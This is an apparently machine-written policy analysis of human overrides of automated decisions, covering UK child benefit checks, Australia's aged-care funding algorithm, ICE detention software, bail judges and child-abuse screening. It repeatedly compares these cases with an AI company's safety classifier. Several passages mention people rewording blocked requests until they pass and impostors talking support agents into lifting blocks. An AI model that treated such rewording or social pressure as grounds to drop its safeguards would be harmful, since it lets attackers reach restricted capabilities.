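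HMRC removed the PAYE check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff weren't available in time, and HMRC thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. A workshop of operations, analytical and policy staff therefore moved it to the end of the process. The Treasury had given an MP a vaguer reason, "to streamline the process", in UK Parliament's *Child Benefit* (2025).

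HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants by October. Many of them received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. One man told The Detail that he was "absolutely raging" at having to prove he lived in his own country when his Tesco payroll record would have shown it (*HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*).

In the latest figures, which HMRC's chief executive sent to a parliamentary committee in September (Marks, 2026), HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases. It had confirmed 14,400 claimants as eligible and found 9,300 ineligible. In Northern Ireland, where people often fly out and come home by road through Ireland, 744 of 826 claimants were eligible.

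The missing check explains only part of this. A simplified version that HMRC ran afterwards cleared 5,327 people, about 38 percent of those HMRC had confirmed as eligible or cleared through PAYE by April 2026. The other 8,829 would probably have lost their payments for a while even if HMRC had run that check first. The pilot, which HMRC considered a success, included the full check and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families.

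HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October 2025. When it restarted in March 2026, it restored the check and also gave claimants a month to reply before it suspended payments. The month to reply probably matters more, because it protects every eligible claimant who replies in time, including self-employed people whom PAYE doesn't cover. Almost half of the roughly 650 new cases closed by late July involved ineligible claimants, so HMRC was still finding many wrong payments.

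### Would an override have been enough?

The four schemes had different faults, so an override would have helped in some more than others.

| Scheme | Main faults besides lost discretion | What a caseworker's override could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Unlawful formula, ignored warnings | Cancelled the debts of people who got through to someone |
| MiDAS | Incomplete data, poor notice | Stopped many false accusations |
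| Dutch childcare benefit | Harsh law, upheld in court | Little until the law or its reading changed |
| UK child benefit | Patchy travel data, penalty before proof | Little without payroll evidence |

MiDAS is the strongest case for the usual lesson that staff should review automated decisions. When state employees eventually checked the files, they reversed a large share of the findings, and they could presumably have rejected many of them before the agency accused anyone. Even in this case, an employee working from the same incomplete record as the computer might have reached the same conclusion.

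Robodebt is a weaker case because staff ran its first version. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* lists a manual programme among the scheme's phases, and the Royal Commission found that this programme already used employers' figures to raise debts when recipients didn't respond. The staff running it were applying an unlawful rule.

There were also far too many cases for officers to review. After September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. At the old pace, reviewing the first 866,857 cases would have taken 43 years. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, officers with formal authority over every debt would have had real authority over very few. An override that depends on a complaint wouldn't have reached the 60 percent of people in the pilots who never made contact.

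The old compliance officers had mostly investigated cases before anyone made a decision, rather than overriding decisions afterwards. Giving staff an override restores their final say, but not the phone calls and pay records that made their judgement useful. HMRC had the same problem. It told the National Audit Office that staff made each suspension manually, using guidance. But those staff didn't have the payroll evidence in front of them. A support agent who has only the penetration tester's letter would be in much the same position.

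Making decisions easier to reverse can also let ineligible people through. To clear the backlog, HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents. The National Audit Office thinks this probably lowered the standard of evidence. HMRC confirmed 38 percent of matches as ineligible, down from 54 percent in the pilot, and some of the people it cleared may well have been living abroad.

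The British case also shows a risk in giving staff more freedom. HMRC said its staff had "felt empowered" to drop the check, and an internal audit found that they had decided this at too low a level and without a formal risk assessment. Discretion over one family's claim is a much smaller power than discretion over the procedure for 23,794 of them, so an organisation could reasonably give caseworkers the first and reserve the second for someone senior who is accountable for the results.

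That senior person also needs to be willing to stop the whole scheme. HMRC began fixing its process within two to four weeks of problems emerging. Australia's Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised Robodebt at the start of 2017, when its faults had become obvious, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. Individual overrides could not have made up for that delay, just as support agents could not make up for a faulty classifier by lifting its blocks one at a time.

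### The limits of inquiry evidence

Governments set up inquiries after disasters, so inquiry reports are weak evidence of how often removing discretion causes one. If 90 of every 100 new benefit systems reduced staff discretion, and this had no effect on the risk of disaster, nine in ten disasters would still involve systems that had reduced it. Inquiries also leave out successes, such as the better decisions under full software support that Bovens and Zouridis cite.

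Warnings are hard to interpret for the same reason. An inquiry that knows how a scheme ended will look for the people who predicted it, and Taylor and Collins were right. But large projects routinely attract objections, and no Royal Commission examines the ones that prove unfounded. Managers plainly should have investigated these warnings, especially the legal ones, but that doesn't mean any worried employee should be able to stop a programme.

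Mistakes in the other direction are also less likely to come to light, because someone who receives money wrongly has reason to keep quiet, while a family that loses its benefit complains. Auditors sometimes find these cases. WEMU's *House lawmakers hear from OAG, UIA over fifth pandemic-related unemployment audit* (2024) reports that Michigan's auditor found that the agency behind MiDAS fell short in detecting fraud during the pandemic. The imbalance is probably worse for an AI company, because a blocked tester will write to support, but an attacker who has persuaded an agent to lift a block won't report the mistake.

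HMRC's pilot and first rollout come closest to a comparison of the same scheme with and without a human check, but HMRC changed several other things between them. It lengthened the form for many claimants and later accepted confirmation by phone. The travel data also went back five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. The difference in results therefore doesn't measure the effect of the check alone.

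## Australia's aged care assessment tool and the dispute over restoring an override

In November 2025, six years after Robodebt ended, Australia began using an algorithm to set how much government-funded care an older person gets at home. The responsible department had told assessors they would be able to override the result, but it withdrew that promise before the system started. Politicians, charities and the national ombudsman have argued since then about whether to restore the override and who should hold it.

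### How the tool sets a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person, asks about their health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. If necessary, the assessor also uses any of the tool's 11 clinical tests, which cover areas such as memory and mobility. An algorithm then determines whether the person qualifies for ongoing home support. In the main programme, Support at Home, it also assigns one of eight funding levels.

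Internal papers released by the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing under freedom-of-information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do, and the second covers how well their existing help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make a person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help. Suppose two widowers both need help to shower and dress, but one lives with a daughter who helps him every morning. The two men would differ in the second layer but not the first. If the other man is also losing his memory, the third layer might separate them further.

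The government's published rules explain the first two layers but not the equations behind the third. An assessor could therefore see the resulting level but not how much each answer had contributed to it.

An official called an assessment delegate formally approves the services and the level, but has to apply the criteria in the rules. According to the department, those criteria allow only the home support level that the algorithm produces.

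### The override that disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department's papers show that little of it remained. The department planned to release a new edition of its assessment manual on 31 October 2025, the day before the system started. Under that edition, assessors could still override the tool to recommend short-term help (restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care) or a place in residential care. They could not change the level of ongoing home support, for example from 3 to 4. In its prepared answers, the department also ruled out an exception for First Nations people.

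The override button stayed in the software, with a prompt for the assessor's reason. The department planned to monitor its use and raise any unapproved use with the assessors' employers. The department could instead have let assessors record their disagreements without changing the result, which would have shown how often trained staff thought the algorithm was wrong.

The department also prepared an answer to the question of how it would know the algorithm was right without clinical judgement. The answer cited the 22,000 assessments used to build the algorithm, which came from a trial that began in April 2023. But Taylor Fry, the consultants who reviewed the trial data, had treated the data mainly as material for a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. Whether the system would work well enough to remove the human was outside the scope of their review. They also thought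 it prudent to run such a system for a while before letting it determine funding. The trial data is a good basis for building a formula but provides little evidence of how the formula performs when nobody can correct it.

The legal basis for barring overrides is also disputed. The department relied on section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets the criteria for each level. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) objected that the section does not mention overriding assessments, and that nobody had suggested such a ban to the committee that scrutinised the rules, on which he sits. Both points may be correct, but a rule that fixes the criteria for each level can rule out overrides without mentioning them. The Ombudsman later agreed with the department that current law gives assessors no power to override.

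The department's main reasons are consistency and equity. It says people with similar needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. It also says funds are limited, so an assessor who generously raises one person's level leaves less for others. An opponent of restoring the override, quoted by Aged Care Insite, argued that "unfettered discretion" would also slow access to care. Delay is a concern because the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, for an average of 53.5 days.

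The consistency argument is strong, but an algorithm can treat people with the same answers alike and still underfund all of them. A critique in Aged Care Insite suggests that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, but acknowledges that no studies show how well its assessments predict the services people need.

The same critique warns that errors compound across the 11 clinical tests. If each test had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 43 percent. But assessors use only the tests they need, and with three tests the chance falls to 14 percent. Many of those errors also wouldn't change the funding level.

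### What the review figures show

Liao reports that people requested 989 reviews of the tool's decisions from November 2025 to early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. Liao calls this a nearly sixfold rise, but the newer figure covers only about seven months, so the monthly rate rose about tenfold, from 14 to 141.

The department had finalised 606 of the 989 requests by early June. The four outcomes that Liao lists account for 541 of them.

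| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not explained | 65 | 11% |

Reviewers changed 132 (59 percent) of the 224 decisions they either affirmed or changed, which a critic of the tool could cite against it. A defender could reply that reviewers changed only a small share of all results. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace they would have done about 117,000 in seven months, which would mean reviewers changed roughly one result in 900.

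Neither figure is an error rate. The 59 percent comes from people who believed they had a case and pursued it to a decision, and the one in 900 would be an error rate only if everybody who didn't complain got the right level. Some of those people were probably too ill to send a written request within the 28 days allowed, or didn't know they could. The withdrawals are also ambiguous, because a person might withdraw after a new assessment solved the problem or after giving up.

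Reviewers also seem to be bound by the same rules as the delegates. If so, a reviewer who starts from the same answers must reach the same level, much as the Dutch Council of State kept approving full repayment of childcare benefit. The 132 changed decisions would then mostly reflect wrong or missing answers. In the 92 affirmed decisions, staff would have applied the rules correctly, but the level could still be far too low for the person's needs.

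The tenfold rise is good evidence that people were unhappy. But a new Aged Care Act and a new programme with its own fees started on the same day as the tool, and people learned from months of press coverage that they could complain.

### Parliament, the Ombudsman and the government's reply

In February 2026 the independent MP Monique Ryan asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether the reforms were just "robo aged care" (Egan 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Motor neurone disease, which can disable a person within months, became the best-known example of the tool's failings. Liao reports that the tool repeatedly failed to recognise how urgent these cases were. On 3 June the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. Changing the rule for the whole group was a sensible way to fix this particular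 fault, because a diagnosis is easy to verify and the problem kept recurring.

The opposition Coalition, the Greens and the independent senator David Pocock wanted a general override power instead. Their bill, as Aged Care Insite describes it, would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how staff had used the tool, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could seek a backdated reassessment. On this description, assessors could only move people up, so their mistakes wouldn't offset one another in the budget. This strengthens the department's concern about limited funds.

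The Senate passed the bill on 2 July, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). Wallace notes in *Coalition wins Senate backing to restore human judgement to aged care assessments* that the governing Labor party voted against it. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. Shortly before the vote, the government had offered human intervention in "outlier" cases.

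The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, had begun looking into the tool in April. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) objected that an inquiry into complaints alone could miss the central problem, the algorithm itself. The Ombudsman's report came out on 26 October. Its main finding, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had also failed to comply with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations, on review routes and on auditing automated decisions. The Ombudsman recommended a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests.

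The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. The recommendation therefore rests only on the argument that officials shouldn't have to approve a result they believe is wrong when nobody outside the department can check how the system reached it. That is a reasonable argument for some kind of override, but it doesn't show how often staff would use one or whether they would use it well.

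The Ombudsman said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could scrutinise it. Both descriptions are fair, because experts can easily read regression equations, but only once they are published. The department released information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it wasn't yet clear whether outsiders could use it to reproduce a result.

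EconoTimes reports that the department did not accept the proposed law and instead referred to its escalation process for complex cases, which covers less than the law would. The government plans to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the algorithms, with a report due in the first half of 2027.

In November, a Senate committee recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). In its interim report, the committee also blamed flawed scoring for severe delays and for premature moves into hospital or residential care, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The Inspector-General of Aged Care had made a similar complaint in July in *Submission to the Support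 at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026), but blamed co-payments, rising prices and over-reliance on hardship processes as well as the tool. Nobody has yet separated the effect of the scoring from the effect of the fees.

### Pressure on the inputs

An assessor who disagrees with a result can't change it directly. According to Liao, the new escalation pathway lets assessors amend the answers entered into the system, but the algorithm still sets the funding. After a decision, a delegate who finds an error has 42 days to request a correction.

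Amending an assessment is often right, for example when the assessor left out a memory test, or when a daughter later calls to say that her father has been falling at night. Taylor Fry found that assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them that the tests were important.

But an assessor who is sure that level 4 is too low can use the same function to reach level 5. Many of the answers involve judgement, so the assessor can decide that a man who showers alone on a good day needs help, change the answer, and run the algorithm again. Assessors hardly need to know the equations if they can keep adjusting answers until the level changes. There are no published figures on how often this happens, and most amendments may well be honest. Still, assessors have a clear incentive to adjust answers this way, and it is strongest for conscientious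 assessors who have met the person and expect them to come to harm.

Adjusted answers are worse than an open override in several ways. An override leaves a record of who disagreed with the algorithm and why, whereas an adjusted answer looks like an ordinary observation. Results will again vary between assessors, since only some will adjust answers, and the department can't detect that variation by counting overrides. The adjusted answers also enter the data the department uses to monitor and refine the algorithm. If assessors quietly correct the algorithm's worst results, the data will understate how much correction it needs.

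AI companies should expect the same thing. A penetration tester who can't get a block lifted will reword her request until it passes, and the company never learns that its classifier was wrong. A support agent who can't grant an exemption but can edit a customer's file may relabel a freelancer as a security firm. An impostor could talk even a well-meaning agent into the same edit, and nobody reviewing the overrides would find it.

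Poor information is a separate problem that an override may not solve. In *Clinical staff leaving Single Assessment System jobs as in-person assessments abandoned* (Egan, 2026), two former assessors describe corner-cutting, a lack of training and a shift to assessments by phone or online. Two people who left their jobs unhappy are weak evidence about a national workforce. Still, an assessor who has never seen a person's bathroom may be no better able than the algorithm to judge whether that person can wash safely.

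### Who would correct a wrong level

The proposals differ mainly in who would make the decision and how soon.

| Remedy | Who decides | Which cases | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override at assessment | Assessor under the Senate bill, delegate under the Ombudsman's proposal | Any result that they judge wrong under the legal test | Before the decision takes effect |
| Escalation | System Governor | "Extenuating circumstances" | After referral; planned for January 2027 |
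| Later review | Departmental reviewer | Anyone who asks in writing within 28 days | After the decision; already available |

The Senate bill gives the power to the assessor, who knows most about the case but is also the person a worried family can press hardest. Under the Ombudsman's version, the assessor would make the case and the delegate would decide, which puts some distance between the family and the decision-maker. Its weakness is the "best interests" test, which a delegate could use to justify nearly any increase because more care is in almost every frail person's interests. "Clinically inappropriate" is a stricter standard, particularly if the delegate has to name the fact that the algorithm did not account for.

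The System Governor is the Aged Care Act's title for the head of the department, who would presumably hand the work to a small team. That team could apply one set of criteria and compare cases from across the country, which would meet most of the department's concern about consistency. It would have to be much larger if the rules allowed many referrals, since just 5 percent of 200,000 assessments a year would give it 10,000 cases to review. If the rules allow few referrals, assessors will have the same reason as now to adjust the answers instead. The team would also belong to the department that built the algorithm and pays for the care.

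Later review is the weakest of the three for people who are deteriorating quickly, and it helps only those who request it. A reviewer who must apply the same criteria can correct a wrong answer in an assessment, but can't change the formula if the formula is at fault.

For this scheme, the Ombudsman's arrangement with the tighter test looks best, if the department publishes how often delegates use the override and has other clinicians check a sample without knowing the original result. A mistaken increase costs public money and may delay someone else's care, but the department can reassess the person later. An AI company that wrongly lifts a safeguard may be unable to correct the mistake later, so it has more reason to accept the delays of an escalation team.

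## Override records from immigration, courts and child protection

The Australian Ombudsman recommended an override without figures on how often or how well officials would use it. Several other agencies already let staff override an algorithm and record when they do. One of the largest sets of records comes from US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests people it wants to deport and decides whether to detain them while their cases proceed.

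### The US detention tool

From early 2013, ICE officers ran almost every adult they took into custody through a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, reconstructed its rules from documents they obtained through years of requests and a lawsuit. The officer first noted any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious illness, and the program checked whether the law required detention. The program then added up points for danger to the public and for the likelihood of absconding, and rated each risk low, medium or high. The two ratings produced one of four results: release, detention with the option of bond (a payment that lets the person leave), detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor with no recommendation.

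Officers had to give reasons if they disagreed with the program's recommendation, and a supervisor made the final decision in every case. ICE acknowledged that the program ignored some relevant facts, including how long someone had lived in the country lawfully, so there were good grounds for some overrides. But ICE also told supervisors to override any recommendation that conflicted with their local office's policy on custody and bond, whatever the facts of the case.

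Koulish and Calvo analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 in *The Human Factor* (2019). With the version of the program in use around the 2012 election, officers disagreed with 32.6 percent of low security risk scores and 17.8 percent of high ones. With the version in use before the 2016 election, those rates fell to 20.3 percent and 1.7 percent.

Some of these objections seem to have had little to do with the person in custody. The ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president on Monday 26 September 2016. Officers disagreed in 43.5 percent of low-risk cases on the Tuesday and 53.1 percent on the Wednesday, compared with an average of 26 percent over the surrounding six weeks. The scoring rules hadn't changed. With about 115 low-risk cases a day, chance is an unlikely explanation, although an unusual group of arrests that week could have contributed.

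ICE reduced overrides of its risk assessment software mainly by changing the software. A 2015 government review, cited in Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, found that staff overrode nearly 22 percent of its recommendations in the first year and 7.6 percent after changes in 2014. According to Evans and Koulish, ICE had altered the scores so that characteristics it once treated as low risk now counted as moderate. The drop in overrides therefore does not by itself show that the software became more accurate. When Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the scores and the changes, ICE produced none.

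AI companies also adjust their safeguards when people report wrong blocks. This works if those people have information that the classifier lacks. But if sales staff lift blocks to please large customers, a company that treats every override as a correction will build that bias into the classifier.

### When the release option disappeared

Koulish and Evans (2022), in *Punishing with Impunity*, found that the program recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time. In New York, ICE removed the bond recommendation in about February 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. The New York Civil Liberties Union, or NYCLU (2020), compiled the New York office's final decisions for a lawsuit against ICE:

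| Year | Decisions | Released or eligible for bond | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 8 January) | 5,159 | 2,072 | 60% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 1,584 | 60% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 161 | 92% |
| 2016 | 1,524 | 85 | 94% |
| 2017 | 2,969 | 75 | 97% |
| 2018 | 3,288 | 46 | 99% |

The largest change came in 2015, two years before the release recommendation disappeared. But the office handled only half as many people that year, and the number it detained without bond fell from 2,336 to 1,765. The Obama administration had just told ICE to focus on certain groups, so officers may have stopped arresting many of the people they would have released before. The yearly totals can't separate this from the effect of the software.

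Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares decisions just before and just after 5 June 2017, when ICE removed the release recommendation from its risk assessment program. The share of people ICE released, with or without bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. Before the change, officers had rejected well over half of release recommendations and almost no detention recommendations. Afterwards, they could still release people, but they overrode the program only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to reverse those overrides. ICE changed the program's flight-risk scores at the same time, so Hausman can't tell how much of the effect came from removing the recommendation.

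A recommendation may matter partly because it protects the person who follows it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to recommendations changing the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can point to that advice if the person then commits a crime. After June 2017, by contrast, ICE officers could release people only against the program's advice.

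The software was only part of the cause. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* (2020) dates the shift to February 2017, when, after Trump took office, officers began rejecting the program's recommendations more often. On this account, the June change formalised what officers were already doing.

Detainees could ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but ICE didn't show the judge the program's result. In 2020 a group of them sued, claiming that the New York office had secretly adopted a policy of detaining virtually everyone without bond, according to Judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion in *Velesaca v. Decker*. He ordered the office on 31 March 2020 to return to individual assessments, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case. The two sides settled in 2022.

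The order and the settlement had little lasting effect. Newsday reports that between March 2022 and February 2025 the office released people in 0.8 percent of cases and set bond in 0.4 percent, and that a judge found ICE in "noncompliance". The detainees' lawyers counted one release and no offers of bond from January 2024 to February 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect*. The court has since ordered continued monitoring, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*. Throughout this period, the officials had the authority to release people. Support agents at an AI company could likewise rarely use their authority to lift blocks if the company disciplines them only for lifting the wrong ones.

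### Britain's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses the Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool to recommend what enforcement staff should do next about a migrant. Officials who reject a recommendation must tick boxes and write an explanation, but they can accept one without explaining why, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. EIN cites the Guardian's reporting on training documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International. Privacy International adds that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance, and asks what would stop busy staff from approving everything.

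The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that a member of staff considers every recommendation and that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them. Even if this is true, staff can find one answer easier to give than the other. Computer Weekly reports that Privacy International complained to the ICO in August 2025. Privacy International's summary of the complaint, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, argues that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review.

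The training documents show how the screen works, but measuring its effect on decisions would require rejection rates, ideally from before and after a design change. The American records suggest that this effect depends on how much officials care about the outcome. ICE officers also had to explain their disagreements, yet they disagreed hundreds of thousands of times, mostly in favour of detention. An official with a mild doubt and a long queue of cases is more likely to accept a recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

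An AI company can reasonably ask agents to explain why they lifted a block, because the explanation helps a specialist find mistakes and forged evidence. But if agents never have to explain a refusal, refusing becomes an easy way to clear their queue. The company could ask for a one-line explanation of either decision.

### How much depends on the official

Asylum decisions give some idea of how widely officials differ when no algorithm guides them. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), by the legal scholars Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court granted it to 88 percent. Later figures from TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, still show wide gaps between judges in the same court.

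Nobody knows which of the two Miami judges was right more often, because refused applicants' claims are rarely tested later. But if both had decided the same 100 cases, they would have disagreed on at least 83. One of them must be wrong each time they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 83 percent, an average of about 41 percent. Their actual cases weren't identical, and these were extreme judges, so most pairs would disagree less often.

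### Which bail judges improve on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measured whether overrides improved or worsened bail decisions in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The law there directs judges to release most defendants and to consider only the risk of misconduct (missing a court date or being arrested again before trial). An algorithm recommends release or detention, and judges can ignore it for any reason. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the 62 judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain.

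Some judges simply prefer to release more people than others do. To separate this preference from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores instead:

effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

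A positive number means that the judge did worse than the algorithm.

The algorithm's misconduct rate is hard to calculate because judges detained some of the people it would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done. The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges almost at random within each shift. Different judges therefore saw similar defendants, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The behavior of those defendants is a good guide to how similar defendants would have behaved if stricter judges had released them. For each score cutoff, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent.

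An estimated 14.7 percent of defendants would have committed misconduct if the court had released everybody. Among those the judges did release, the rate was 15.9 percent, so the judges had tended to detain defendants who were safer than average. At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than if they had released people at random.

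That last figure is often the most encouraging one for supporters of human overrides, but it is quite uncertain. Its standard error is 6.1 percentage points, so the true share of judges who beat the algorithm could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 22 percent. There is better evidence that judges differ in skill, since their performance in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their performance in the second half.

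The researchers repeated the analysis with several definitions of misconduct, in case the judges had other goals, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. The result was much the same, including when each type of misconduct was weighted by its cost to society.

The good judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and had similar experience, so neither measure would help identify them in advance. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this was the only clear result among eight characteristics, so it could be a coincidence. The better group was also loosely defined and probably included some judges who did worse than the algorithm. Even with about 610 cases per judge, the researchers generally couldn't tell how well a particular judge performed. An AI company that wants to give override authority to its best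 reviewers would need a lot of cases to find them.

The better judges seem to have used different information. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges put far more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant on pretrial release was arrested for a serious violent offence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats this explanation as suggestive because there were few judges.

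Public scrutiny doesn't appear to solve the problem. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three researchers, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

These judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. The study is therefore strong evidence against letting people override an algorithm after a quick look at a file. It is less informative about reviewers who have time to learn something new.

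### Child-abuse screeners and a faulty score

Staff on a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did have another source of information, because they talk to callers when deciding whether to send an investigator to a family. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that used county records to score each case from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home scored 18 or more, the program marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff investigated only 66 percent of these cases.

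The county later discovered that the program had been misreading some of its records, often by treating missing results as zeros, so some of the scores screeners saw were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and checked how screeners had responded to the wrong ones.

Screeners sent an investigator in 57 percent of the cases that the program had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66 percent of all marked cases. They were better at catching scores that were too low. When the program showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct score was higher, they sent investigators in nearly 60 percent of cases, compared with around 30 percent of other cases with the same displayed score. Among the families they visited, investigators offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low and to 15 percent of the others.

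The screeners may not have noticed the errors in the scores. Someone who decided from the call alone would also have investigated more of the families whose scores were too low. But the screeners didn't ignore the program altogether, since after its launch they investigated 71 percent of the cases whose correct scores met the mandatory threshold, up from 58 percent of comparable cases before.

The staff were also well placed to correct the fault, because they could still open the records that the program had misread. They had learned to do the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues don't know whether newer staff would do as well. Because the study was observational rather than a randomised trial, the researchers couldn't test which of these conditions mattered most.

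As in Meehl's broken-leg example, the screeners had facts the program lacked, from a phone call and accurate records. Most of the judges had a report that added little useful information to the score. A reviewer who tries to guess from the penetration tester's account history whether she might misuse an exploit is closer to a bail judge than to a screener.

Even people with good information may correct mistakes in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on sentencing in Maryland, where some recommended sentences were wrong because of human error. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

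### Rules that allow overrides in one direction

From 2014, Polish job centres used a computerised questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. It attributed this partly to lack of time and fear of questions from supervisors. Poland ended the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

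Spain's VioGén system estimates the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again, and the risk level determines how much police protection she gets. Officers can raise the level but can't lower it. According to a 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, they kept the computer's result in about 95 percent of cases. The ban on lowering the level makes sense if a woman may die because her level is too low, while a level that is too high mainly takes up police time. The ban also means officers can't redirect protection to someone else when they know a level is too high.

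| System | Limit on overrides | How often staff overrode |
|---|---|---|
| US immigration detention, before June 2017 | Written reasons, supervisor decides | Most release recommendations, almost no detention recommendations |
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | None | 12% of release recommendations, 54% of detention recommendations |
| Allegheny child-abuse hotline | Supervisor must approve closing a marked case | 34% of marked cases |
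| Polish job centres | Clerk could change the profile | 0.58% |
| Spanish police | Increases only | About 5% |

The formal rules explain little of this variation. Polish clerks were allowed to change the result but almost never did, while screeners in Allegheny County overrode a third of marked cases even though they needed approval. ICE had no rule against overriding detention recommendations, but its officers rarely overrode them. Hausman suggests that the officers lacked the independence of judges because they answered to supervisors who could reverse them. A company that wants its staff to use an override will probably have to change what managers reward as well as what the rules permit.

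A one-way rule like Spain's could still be useful for an AI company. Support agents could be allowed to restrict a suspicious account immediately but not to lift a restriction. An impostor who deceived them would then gain no access, though he might persuade them to lock a rival's account. Someone else would need the authority to lift restrictions, and would have to act quickly enough that wrongly blocked customers didn't give up.

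### Outcomes that nobody observes

Override records also tend to show one kind of mistake more than the other. If ICE releases someone who then disappears, the officer's mistake is on file, but nobody finds out if it detains someone who would have attended every hearing. Officers who learn only from known mistakes will become stricter over time, even if they were already too strict. The child protection hotline's records lack outcomes for children whose cases the screeners closed, unless somebody calls again.

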